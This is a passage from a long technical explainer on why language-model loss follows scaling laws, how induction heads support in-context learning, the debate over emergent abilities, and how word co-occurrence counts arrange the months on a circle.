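With these exponents, ten times as much text multiplies the horizon by 3.7 for TinyStories and 3.4 for WikiText. The excess loss falls to 65% of its earlier value for TinyStories and 72% for WikiText. Halving the excess loss would take a little over 40 times as much text for TinyStories and nearly 140 times as much for WikiText.

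The predictions agree well with the measurements, although the TinyStories exponent drifts downwards as the fit includes larger amounts of text. This may be because the horizon is approaching the longest context the model can accept, where Cagnetta and colleagues expect their formula to fail.

A more demanding test is to compare the loss curves for separate context lengths. The loss after 4 tokens of context and the loss after 40 follow different curves as the training text grows. According to the theory, these curves should coincide if P is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. They coincided closely for both collections, though the curves of the Llama-style models matched best with a β of about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. The team has no explanation for this difference. The team also checked the assumption about δ on TinyStories and found that, for contexts of up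 to 12 tokens, the remaining error fell faster than the overall loss, as the theory requires.

The WikiText result is less secure than it looks in the table. Its γ comes from only three context lengths, and its β holds only up to a distance of about 32 tokens, beyond which the correlations follow a different slope.

The way the team fitted its curves is a bigger concern. The theory describes the loss above a floor, but the team estimated γ and the measured exponent by fitting straight lines to the logarithm of the whole loss. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Suppose the floor is 1.0 and ten times more text lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.5. The part above the floor halves, which gives an exponent of 0.30, but a straight line through the whole loss gives 0.12.

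Since γ and the measured exponent both come from fits without a floor, they may be too low. Their agreement is evidence that the two slopes are related, but perhaps neither is the true exponent of the excess loss. When Barkeshli and colleagues included a floor, they found exponents between 0.36 and 0.51 for small models trained on educational web pages. Differences in text and training may explain part of the gap between these exponents and those fitted without a floor.

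### Skills learned in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, which they called quanta, such as a single fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed ones first.

Suppose that the k-th most common quantum is needed for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)). For a model that has learned the first n quanta, the excess loss comes from all the rarer ones, and adding up their shares gives:

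excess loss ∝ n^(−α)

If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, then n is proportional to the model's size and the exponent for size is α. Quantum k occurs about D × k^(−(α+1)) times in D tokens, so if the model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, it learns a number of quanta proportional to D^(1/(α+1)). The exponent for text is therefore α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the exponent for size.

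Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset to fit these assumptions. It had 500 tasks, each of which was to determine whether three particular bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. Task frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Networks learned each task rather suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, at least in data designed for it.

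The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, a family of open models trained on the same text, the loss fell with size at an exponent of 0.083, so the frequencies of the quanta should follow a slope of −1.083. To find the quanta, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change its weights in similar ways during training. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, and the group sizes followed a slope of about −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they counted this as agreement. But Barkeshli and colleagues found that including a floor nearly doubles the Pythia exponent. The expected slope would then be about −1.16, which also fits the measurement, so this test distinguishes poorly between exponents that differ by a factor of two.

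Prediction of most individual tokens also improved gradually, across several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggested that such tokens depend on many quanta at once, but conceded that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Their view has some later support. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which measuring the loss separately for groups of examples revealed breakthroughs that the average had hidden. It also cites evidence that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, so frequency alone cannot determine the order of learning.

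### From word frequencies to scaling laws

The quantization model assumes its power law of frequencies. Word frequencies do follow a power law, Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) derived the scaling law from Zipf's law in three steps. Zipf's law leads to Heaps' law, under which the number of different words in a text grows more slowly than its length. Heaps' law leads to Hilberg's hypothesis, which leads to the scaling law.

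Dębowski's main example is an artificial text called a Santa Fe process, which describes an endless list of yes-or-no facts. Each token gives the number of one fact and whether it is true. The first mention of fact 812 carries one bit of new information, and later mentions carry none. If a few facts come up often and most come up rarely, readers keep meeting new facts, but less and less often. Dębowski points out that the quantization model is mathematically the same process.

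Dębowski also used the process to calculate exponents. Studies of large bodies of text suggest that the sublinear part of a text's information grows as its length to the power 0.8. From this, he calculated an exponent of 0.2 for training text and 0.25 for model size. Kaplan and colleagues found 0.095 and 0.076. For more general kinds of text, Dębowski's theorems give only an upper limit on how fast the loss can fall.

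Dębowski notes that his derivation doesn't need the correlations between tokens to fade as a power law, an assumption that Cagnetta and colleagues make. However, his derivation gives a limit on the exponent for text, while theirs predicts the exponent for a model that learns from noisy samples. If the γ of TinyStories held at every length, his limit would be 0.325. Their prediction is lower, at 0.185, because the fading correlations prevent such a model from using all the information in the text.

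### Too many features for the available dimensions

In the quantization model, a network that is too small leaves out the rarest skills. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that language models store everything, but imperfectly. A model's vocabulary has many more tokens than its vectors have dimensions, so the tokens' vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, and they overlap. Representing more features than a space has dimensions is called superposition.

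The team studied a small network that compresses a list of features into m numbers and is trained to restore the list from them. They controlled how much superposition the network used by changing one training setting. With little superposition, the network stored only the most common features. The loss then depended on how often the other features occurred, much as in the quantization model, and it followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

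With strong superposition, the network stored all the features, and its errors came from the overlaps between them. When many vectors are spread as evenly as possible in m dimensions, their squared overlap is about 1/m. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical pair is within two degrees of a right angle and has a squared overlap of 0.001. Doubling the width m halves the squared overlap, and the loss falls with it. This relationship held for a wide range of feature frequencies, unless common features were far more frequent than rare ones.

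Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with between about 100 million and 70 billion weights. The overlaps in the table that turns the final vector into token scores fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91), and the Chinchilla results implied m^(−0.88). Doubling the width would therefore remove nearly half of this part of the loss, but would require 5.7 times as many weights with Chinchilla's proportions.

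These exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, but something else could produce them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the measurements support an interpretation of the output table but do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Wider models also usually have more layers, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the extra layers reduce the loss at a similar rate. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion weights. A better test would change the overlaps directly and check whether the loss changed by the predicted amount.

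### Power laws from random graphs

Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether the data need to contain a power law. They made a random network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 links, so each point had around 13 neighbours. A walker moved repeatedly from a point to a random neighbour, and the list of points it visited became the training text. No point was much more common than the others, and correlations between points faded exponentially with distance.

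The loss of a two-layer transformer trained on these walks still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 0.75 for the amount of text and 1.03 for model size. The squared error of a power-law fit was about 1/24 that of an exponential fit for the text curves, and about 1/7 for the model-size curves.

Simple counting would also produce a power law here. After D steps, the squared error of estimates made by counting the walker's choices would be proportional to 1/D, and the excess loss would shrink at the same rate. The exponent would be 1, so the transformer improved more slowly than a table of counts would.

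A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence of a power law in the data. But this result doesn't refute Cagnetta and colleagues. A walker's next step depends only on its current position, so a longer horizon doesn't help, and all the improvement comes from learning how likely each next step is from each position. In their theory, δ sets the exponent in this case. Their claim about natural language depends on the measured values of β and γ, which the random-walk results don't affect.

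The structure of the data did affect the exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on text generated from the frequencies of word pairs, on text written by small transformers, and on real web pages. The exponent for model size was 0.98 for the word pairs, 0.55 for text from a one-layer transformer, and about 0.50 for both text from a two-layer transformer and the web pages. The exponent for the amount of text changed less, from 0.55 to 0.41. Barkeshli and colleagues caution that most of their exponents depended on which part of the curve they fitted.

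### Where the explanations conflict

Cagnetta and colleagues explain the effect of more text, and Liu and colleagues explain the effect of greater width. Both explanations could be right, since the Chinchilla formula has separate terms for text and size. The quantization model covers both effects, and it is easier to test because it predicts the exponent for text from the exponent for size. With the original Chinchilla exponent for size, 0.34, it predicts 0.25 for text, close to the fitted 0.28. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, the exponent for size is 0.35, so the model predicts 0.26 for text, but the fitted value is 0.37. This contradicts the model, which doesn't allow the exponent for text to be larger than the one for size. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model also usually predicts too small an exponent for training steps.

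Small models do worse because they lack rare skills, according to the quantization account, or because their features interfere with one another, according to the superposition account. If the features are tokens, the superposition account fits the measurements better. Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near 1, so leaving out the rarest tokens would give an exponent for size near zero, far below any measured value. But skills are not tokens, and their frequencies may fall off more steeply. Training models on texts with different frequency distributions could help decide between the accounts, because the exponent for size should change if small models lack rare skills and stay nearly the same if interference is the cause.

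None of these accounts explains the law for computation on its own. Dębowski writes that nobody seems to have derived it yet. But if the exponents for model size and amount of text are known, the exponent for computation follows from dividing computation between the two so that loss is lowest. For the Chinchilla data, Barkeshli and colleagues get about 0.18, so ten times as much computation would leave about two-thirds of the avoidable loss.

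Nobody has shown that the agreement on TinyStories and WikiText extends to the largest models. The horizon in those experiments was only a few tens of tokens. At WikiText's rate, 100,000 times more text would extend a horizon of 30 tokens to about 14,000. That estimate assumes a single slope for the correlations, but WikiText's slope already changes at around 32 tokens. A proper test would need large models trained the same way on increasing amounts of text.

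If the theory holds at that scale, a better network design of the same kind would lower the whole curve without making it steeper. Cagnetta and colleagues think a different kind of design might do better. On artificial languages with a simple hierarchy, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, can learn from less text than the theory suggests, though this advantage may not carry over to natural language.

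## GPT-3, induction heads and abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Scaling laws predict a model's average loss, but not which abilities it will have. The most surprising thing about GPT-3 in 2020 was that it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, even though nobody had trained it to do this. Brown and colleagues called this ability in-context learning.

The clearest cases were puzzles that people rarely write down. In one, the researchers put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, so that "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and the model had to restore the word. With 100 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 66.9% right. It got 38.6% right when the letters were rotated ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably"), and it could not restore words spelled backwards. With only one example, scores fell by half or more, and with none, the model rarely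 solved any of the puzzles. The puzzles are harder for GPT-3 than they look because it reads tokens and has to work out which letters each token contains.

Such puzzles are unlikely to occur in the training text, so Brown and colleagues thought that GPT-3 was learning to solve them from the prompt, though they couldn't be certain. On more familiar tasks, the examples may do little more than show what kind of answer to give. GPT-3 could already answer many analogy questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, without examples. It scored 53.7% with none and 65.2% with several.

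Larger models also gained more from examples. Across 42 benchmarks, accuracy with several examples rose faster with model size than accuracy with none.

### How an induction head works

Researchers understand one part of this ability well. Attention in each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. GPT-3 has 96 heads per layer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a kind of head that continues a repeated sequence, with help from a head in an earlier layer.

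Suppose the text so far is "violet kettle seven harbour violet kettle", with one token per word. The earlier head attends from each token to the one before it, and adds a record of that token to the vector:

| Position | Token | Record added by the earlier head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | violet | none |
| 2 | kettle | follows "violet" |
| 3 | seven | follows "kettle" |
| 4 | harbour | follows "seven" |
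| 5 | violet | follows "harbour" |
| 6 | kettle | follows "violet" |

At position 6, the induction head's query matches any key with the record "follows 'kettle'". Position 3 has that record, so the head puts most of its attention there. It then copies the token at that position, which raises the score of "seven" as the next token. Once "seven" is in the text, the same steps lead to position 4 and raise the score of "harbour".

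This takes two attention layers, because the key for "seven" has to contain information about the token before it, and in a standard transformer only an earlier attention layer can put it there. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second method in GPT-2, where the earlier head finds the previous "kettle" and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

Induction heads work regardless of which words are in the sequence. Olsson and colleagues identify them using repeated strings of random tokens, which no model could have memorised. A model with these heads can therefore link two tokens that never appeared together in its training text, as long as they have appeared together once in the prompt.

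### A bump in the loss curve

To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th, where it has more context to use. In models with at least two layers, the gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short stretch of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed the same. A gap of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Large models reached this stage 1 or 2% of the way through their training.

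Induction heads formed during the same period of training, and the change was big enough to cause a visible bump in the average loss. One-layer models didn't form induction heads and developed little in-context learning.

The changes in the model's predictions also fit the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicted the opening of the first Harry Potter book before and after the bump. Afterwards, the model was better at completing "The Dursleys" on later mentions. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

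These observations show only a correlation, so the team also ran experiments. They altered the transformer so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which lets a single layer form induction heads, something that normally takes two. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The team also removed heads from small trained models. In models with only attention layers, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. For small models that also had feed-forward layers, the team considered the evidence suggestive.

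They did no such removals on their large models, which had up to 13 billion weights. In those models they found heads that passed the random-token test and also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another worked on lists in which each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, then ended in a number that depended on the two categories. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines with the same two categories, even when the words were different.

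Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size, but they acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. They had only 15 snapshots of each large model's training. Models might also learn a general ability to combine layers at this stage, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time.

### Removing heads from larger models

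Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabled heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the model had to label a string of four letters "Foo" if it repeated a pair, as in Q A Q A, and "Bar" if it was random. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B got 91.3% right. They then disabled the 1% of heads with the strongest induction behaviour, about ten out of 1,024, by replacing their output with its average on other text. Accuracy fell to 59.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers left accuracy at 85.9%.

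They also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Accuracy was then 65.3%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from losing the induction pattern.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, which compares induction heads with function-vector heads. A function-vector head's output represents the task to perform, such as naming a country's capital. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer show the task, then replace one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct answers. If the right answer becomes more likely, that head carries information about the task.

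Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights and found that few heads ranked in the top 2% as both induction heads and function-vector heads. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% of all heads, and induction heads had high function-vector scores. Removing the top induction heads could therefore remove some function-vector heads too. When they kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion weights did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot.

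The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. Yin and Steinhardt repeated Olsson and colleagues' comparison of how well a model predicts the 50th and 500th tokens, and found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Better prediction late in a passage depends heavily on repeated names and phrases, which a model can copy. The answers in Crosbie and Shutova's task, "Foo" and "Bar", also appeared in the prompt, while the answers in Yin and Steinhardt's own tasks did not. Both results can be right if induction heads matter for finding an answer in the context and function-vector heads matter for producing a new one.

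### The kind of text that teaches it

Ordinary text has properties that favour in-context learning. Chan and colleagues (2022) found in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that the ability appears when items come in bursts instead of being spread evenly, and when there are many rare items. "Dursley", for example, is rare in English as a whole, so a model gains little from memorising it, but it will probably occur again on a page where it has occurred once.

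In-context learning was also stronger when the meaning of an item could change from one context to another. *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* (2023) gives homonyms and synonyms as everyday cases. Transformers learned from context on such data, but recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, did not. In Chan and colleagues' first experiments, models that learned from context were worse at storing facts in their weights, and the other way round. (Some tasks are solvable from the weights but not from the context.)

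Chen and colleagues argued in 2024 that parallel structures within a document also help models learn to use examples in a prompt. A travel guide might have one line on the currency of Peru and another, in the same form, on the currency of Chile. A model can predict the second line more easily if it has recognised the pattern in the first, and a prompt with worked examples has the same layout.

Repetition is common in training text. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that 31.7% of the tokens in a training set of 41.7 billion completed a pair already seen in the same passage, such as "Potter" the second time "Mrs Potter" appears. A model that learns to copy therefore lowers its loss on many tokens at once, which probably explains why the change is visible in the average loss.

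### Training with less copying and with more

In the models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that later declined, but no induction head began as a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that learning to copy might help models develop the more abstract skill that function-vector heads provide.

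Şahin and colleagues tested this by removing the reward for copying. They trained two models, each with a billion weights, on the same text, but left out the loss on that 31.7% of tokens for one of them. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the other. Leaving out the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect.

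They then gave both models 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt". The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the model trained with less copying averaged 19.5%. But some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appeared among the examples by chance. When the researchers prevented this, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the other rose to 22.1%. On three tasks about whole sentences, the ordinary model dropped from 39.2% to 4.7%, so nearly all of its apparent skill on them had come from copying.

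The model trained with less copying began to learn these tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model, but without the abrupt change in its loss. It is therefore unlikely that few-shot learning can begin only after such a change. Copying may still play a smaller role, because this model had some weak induction heads. A stricter version, which also left out the loss on near-repetitions, scored below the ordinary model on most tasks under the standard test, but it also lost more than half of its training signal.

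Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, did the opposite and added repetition. They put snippets of 20 random tokens, followed by the same 20 again, before some of the natural passages. About half of the passages had a snippet at the start of training, and the share fell steadily to zero. With total computation held equal, the snippets strengthened induction heads in models of up to a billion weights. They made hardly any difference on standard few-shot benchmarks, where the best billion-weight model trained with snippets scored 24.3 and the one trained only on natural text scored 24.2. On simple tasks such as capitalising a word or picking an item from a list, the model trained only on natural text did best of the billion-weight models.

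Sabry and Belz also found that removing induction heads did the most harm to the models trained on natural text. Models given added practice developed more copying heads but relied on them less. These findings and Şahin and colleagues' results count against the idea that induction heads drive most few-shot learning. Induction heads remain the best explanation of how a model continues a sequence it has just read.

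### Jumps between models of different sizes

A separate dispute concerns abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. For example, GPT-3's accuracy at restoring words with inserted symbols rose much more steeply at the largest model size than before. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

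Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. Take an answer of five tokens that counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model's accuracy is the same at each token and errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right is that accuracy to the fifth power:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of tokens right | Whole answer right |
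|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 59% |

Per-token accuracy rises by the same amount in every row, but the success rate on whole answers stays near zero and then rises steeply. Longer answers make the effect stronger. For a 20-token answer, a per-token accuracy of 0.5 gives a success rate of about one in a million, and 0.9 gives 12%.

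The same arithmetic may explain why OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's programming results using the logarithm of the pass rate. For an answer of fixed length, the negative logarithm of the pass rate is roughly the loss per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so it falls smoothly if the loss on those tokens does.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about prediction, and it implies that a sudden rise in a score is poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model. The rise can still be important, because people often care about the success rate on whole answers, as with a phone number, which is useless if one digit is wrong.

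Some thresholds remain under smoother scoring. Du and colleagues (2024) compared language models of different sizes by their loss. On certain tasks, the models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a particular value, and then they improved. This also happened with scores that give partial credit for the probability of the right answer. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. (OpenAI's list of abilities against loss values is a much looser comparison, since its models also differ in their post-training.)

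A task with several steps might produce such a threshold even if each step improves gradually, because progress on one step doesn't help until the others work too. The threshold would still be real for the task as a whole.

The sudden formation of induction heads is also hard to explain as a product of scoring, because the loss, which is a continuous measure, changed abruptly when they formed. But this happened during the training of individual models, after about the same number of tokens in small and large ones, so it isn't evidence that abilities appear suddenly as models get larger.

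### Why small models miss rare tasks

More recent work examines why larger models learn tasks that smaller ones don't. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, point out that the scaling laws imply a small model can't always catch up by training on more text. In the Chinchilla formula, unlimited text removes the loss term for text but leaves the term for model size. Chinchilla's loss was about 0.25 above the estimated floor. With the original constants, a model with fewer than about 2.9 billion weights could never get that close, however long it trained. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the limit is about 11 billion. Both numbers depend on the formula holding far beyond the data used to fit it, which Huang and colleagues don't take for granted.

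To see what a small model leaves out, they trained simple networks on 32 artificial tasks with different frequencies. Each task had many features to learn, some more important than others. They proved that the best solution for a network with room for N features is to keep the N with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature

Suppose two tasks have frequencies of 0.92 and 0.08, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.102 and 0.058. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.08. A network with room for three features will use them all for the common task, although it could easily learn the rare task if it trained on nothing else. It begins to learn the rare task only when it has room for a fourth feature.

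The theorem describes the best solution but not how training reaches it. A common task changes the weights only to the extent that the network still makes errors on it. In a wide network those errors become small, so the common tasks stop disturbing what the network has learned about rare ones. In a narrow network the errors never become small, so updates from the common tasks erase what the network learned from one example of a rare task before it sees the next.

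Huang and colleagues showed this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then presenting it in one larger batch, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. After each batch, the narrow networks briefly represented the rare task and then lost nearly all of it, while the wide ones kept part of it and built on that with the next batch.

### Invented tasks in real text

The team then trained models from OLMo, an open family of language models, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The models had 4 million to 4 billion weights. The team inserted examples of two invented tasks into the text. Each example was two tokens from a set of 100, followed by a one-token label. In the comparison task, the label depended on which token came first in a hidden order. In the other, the label was the result of modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock.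 Half of the 10,000 possible pairs never appeared in training.

These tasks test whether a model can relate two items that its training text never connected. Learning the hidden order helps a model answer the 5,000 pairs it hasn't seen, whereas memorising the other 5,000 doesn't. Versions of a task ranged in frequency from once every ten batches to about a thousand times per batch. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did, and they gave correct answers for unseen pairs. On modular addition, only the larger models at the higher frequencies went through grokking, in which a model first memorises its examples and much later, often abruptly, starts to get new ones right.

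Huang and colleagues found the hidden order along a single direction in the first layer's activity in models that had learned the comparison task. Their method used interventions, which makes this better evidence than a probe alone. The order was clearer in larger models and in models that had seen the task more often.

The evidence for forgetting is less direct in the language models than in the simple networks. The models learned the comparison task less well when the same number of examples came in larger, less frequent groups. Larger models also kept more of their improvement between groups. The researchers then compared the changes that ordinary text made to the relevant weights with the changes the comparison task would have made. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the similarity in the 20-million-weight model averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch.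 In the billion-weight model it was close to zero. Ordinary text was therefore much more likely to disturb the small model's progress.

In these experiments, small models lack rare skills partly because of interference, so the quantization and superposition accounts of scaling may be less opposed than they seemed. But this interference is between weight updates during training, whereas Liu and colleagues studied overlaps between features in a finished model.

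The findings may also conflict with those of Du and colleagues. If size protects rare skills, a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly could reach the same loss but have different abilities, with the small model better at common tasks and the large one better at rare tasks. Comparing pairs of models matched in this way would show how much a loss threshold depends on size. Huang and colleagues did not test very long training or models above 4 billion weights, and they describe their account as part of the explanation. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*, a news report on their work, describes the dispute over emergence as unresolved.

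The most useful result for forecasting is that the threshold can be calculated for the simple networks. A network can learn a rare feature once it is wide enough that the least useful common feature it keeps is worth less than the rare one. In the example with two tasks, that width is four. The measured losses closely matched the theory's predictions. A similar forecast for a language model would require knowing how often each task appears in its training text. Huang and colleagues used invented tasks because this is hard to count. An addition problem, for example, may appear as digits, as words, in a shopping receipt or in a child's story. A developer who wants a model to have a particular skill may find it easier to add examples of it to the training text than to predict the size at which a model would learn it without them.

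## How word counts place the months of the year on a circle

In Huang and colleagues' invented tasks, every pair of tokens came with a label that depended on a hidden rule. Ordinary text has no such labels, but counts of how often words appear near each other are enough by themselves to put the months of the year in order around a circle.

### King, man and woman

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues used word2vec, a program much simpler than a transformer, to show how much information such counts contain. Word2vec gives each word one vector, which is the same in every context, and adjusts it during training by predicting which words occur nearby. Subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding that for "woman" gives a vector close to that for "queen", although nobody had labelled any word as royal or female.

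In a common version of word2vec, the training software takes real pairs of neighbouring words and adds k random pairs for each real one. The model has to tell them apart. Its score s for a pair is the dot product of two vectors, one for the word and one for its neighbour, and it converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), that the pair is real. Real pairs of the words i and j turn up at a rate of P(i,j), and random ones at a rate of k × P(i) × P(j). The best estimate of the probability is therefore

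P(i,j) / [P(i,j) + k P(i) P(j)]

and the score that produces it is

s = ln [P(i,j) / (P(i) P(j))] − ln k

Levy and Goldberg published this result in 2014. The first term, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. It is zero if they occur together exactly as often as expected by chance.

A small invented table shows why this leads to arithmetic with words. Suppose that chance predicts 20 meetings for every pair, and that the actual counts are:

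| | near "crown" | near "he" | near "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 160 | 40 | 10 |
| queen | 160 | 10 | 40 |
| man | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| woman | 20 | 10 | 40 |

Dividing by 20 and taking base-2 logarithms gives king = (3, 1, −1), queen = (3, −1, 1), man = (0, 1, −1) and woman = (0, −1, 1). King minus man plus woman equals (3, −1, 1), the vector for queen.

The analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen" works because the ratios between word frequencies match. "He" is four times as common near "king" as near "queen", and also four times as common near "man" as near "woman". Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences. The same reasoning applies to real word vectors, although they have far fewer numbers than there are words to count. If the scores of "king" and "man" differ by the same amounts as those of "queen" and "woman" for every neighbouring word, and the neighbours' vectors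 point in enough different directions, then the two difference vectors must be equal.

Real counts are less tidy, and Linzen in 2016 and Rogers and colleagues in 2017 pointed out that the usual test makes the method look better than it is. The test excludes the three words in the question as answers. "Man" and "woman" often have similar vectors, so subtracting one and adding the other may move the point so little that "king" is still the nearest word. With "king" excluded, "queen" can be the answer just because it is the closest remaining word to "king".

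### Why the months form a circle

The months offer a better test, because a theory can predict their whole arrangement from the counts. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) counted how often words appeared within 16 places of each other in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. They used 2.72 billion tokens of text and kept the 25,000 most common words. How often two months appeared together, compared with chance, depended mainly on the interval between them. For example, January and February appeared together about as often as November and December. Moving both months along by the same amount leaves the count roughly unchanged, a property called translation symmetry.

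A table with only four months is enough to show how this produces a circle. The values are invented, and each depends only on the interval:

| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| April | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| July | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| October | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

We can give each month a number, say (1, 0, −1, 0), and multiply this list by the table. The January row gives 4 − 1 = 3, April gives 2 − 2 = 0, July gives 1 − 4 = −3, and October gives 2 − 2 = 0. The result is the original list times three. A list that the multiplication only scales is an eigenvector, one of the table's basic patterns, and the multiplier is its strength.

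The table also multiplies the list (0, 1, 0, −1) by three. The earlier list is a cosine wave with one cycle a year, and this one is a sine wave. They are equally strong because shifting the calendar by three months turns one into the other without changing the table. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) is stronger, with a multiplier of nine, but it is the same for every month, so researchers remove it by subtracting the average.

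The main coordinates of a word vector are the strongest patterns in the table, each scaled by the square root of its strength. Before scaling, with the cosine as one coordinate and the sine as the other, January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1), each a quarter of a circle from the next.

With twelve months, the patterns are waves with k cycles a year. If C(d) is the table's value for months d places apart, the strength of each wave is

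λ(k) = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12), summed over d = 0 to 11

Karkada and colleagues found that C falls roughly exponentially with the interval, which makes the slowest wave the strongest, so the circle is the dominant shape. The next wave has two cycles a year, so it raises January and July and lowers April and October. This bends the circle into a saddle, which researchers call a Pringle after the crisps.

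The symmetry is only approximate in real text. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured it in a smaller Wikipedia collection of 17 million tokens. The average count for each interval explained 87% of the variation between pairs of months. The typical step from one month to the next was 31° around the main circle, where perfect symmetry would give 30°. The months' vectors in the four leading coordinates had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the predicted ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. Shuffled labels gave 0.35. The team first had to separate the month "May" from the verb "may", whose neighbouring words have little to do with the calendar.

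### Language models, years and places

The mathematical proof covers only word2vec and similar methods. To see whether it also describes a transformer, Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion weights, prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months formed the predicted circle in the model's internal activity. With these prompts, even "May" moved towards its proper place from layer to layer, but without the introductory words it stayed out of place in every layer. The researchers cite evidence that language models learn simple word-pair statistics before more complex ones, so later learning may build on the arrangement that the word-pair statistics produce. This is plausible, but they have not proved it for transformers.

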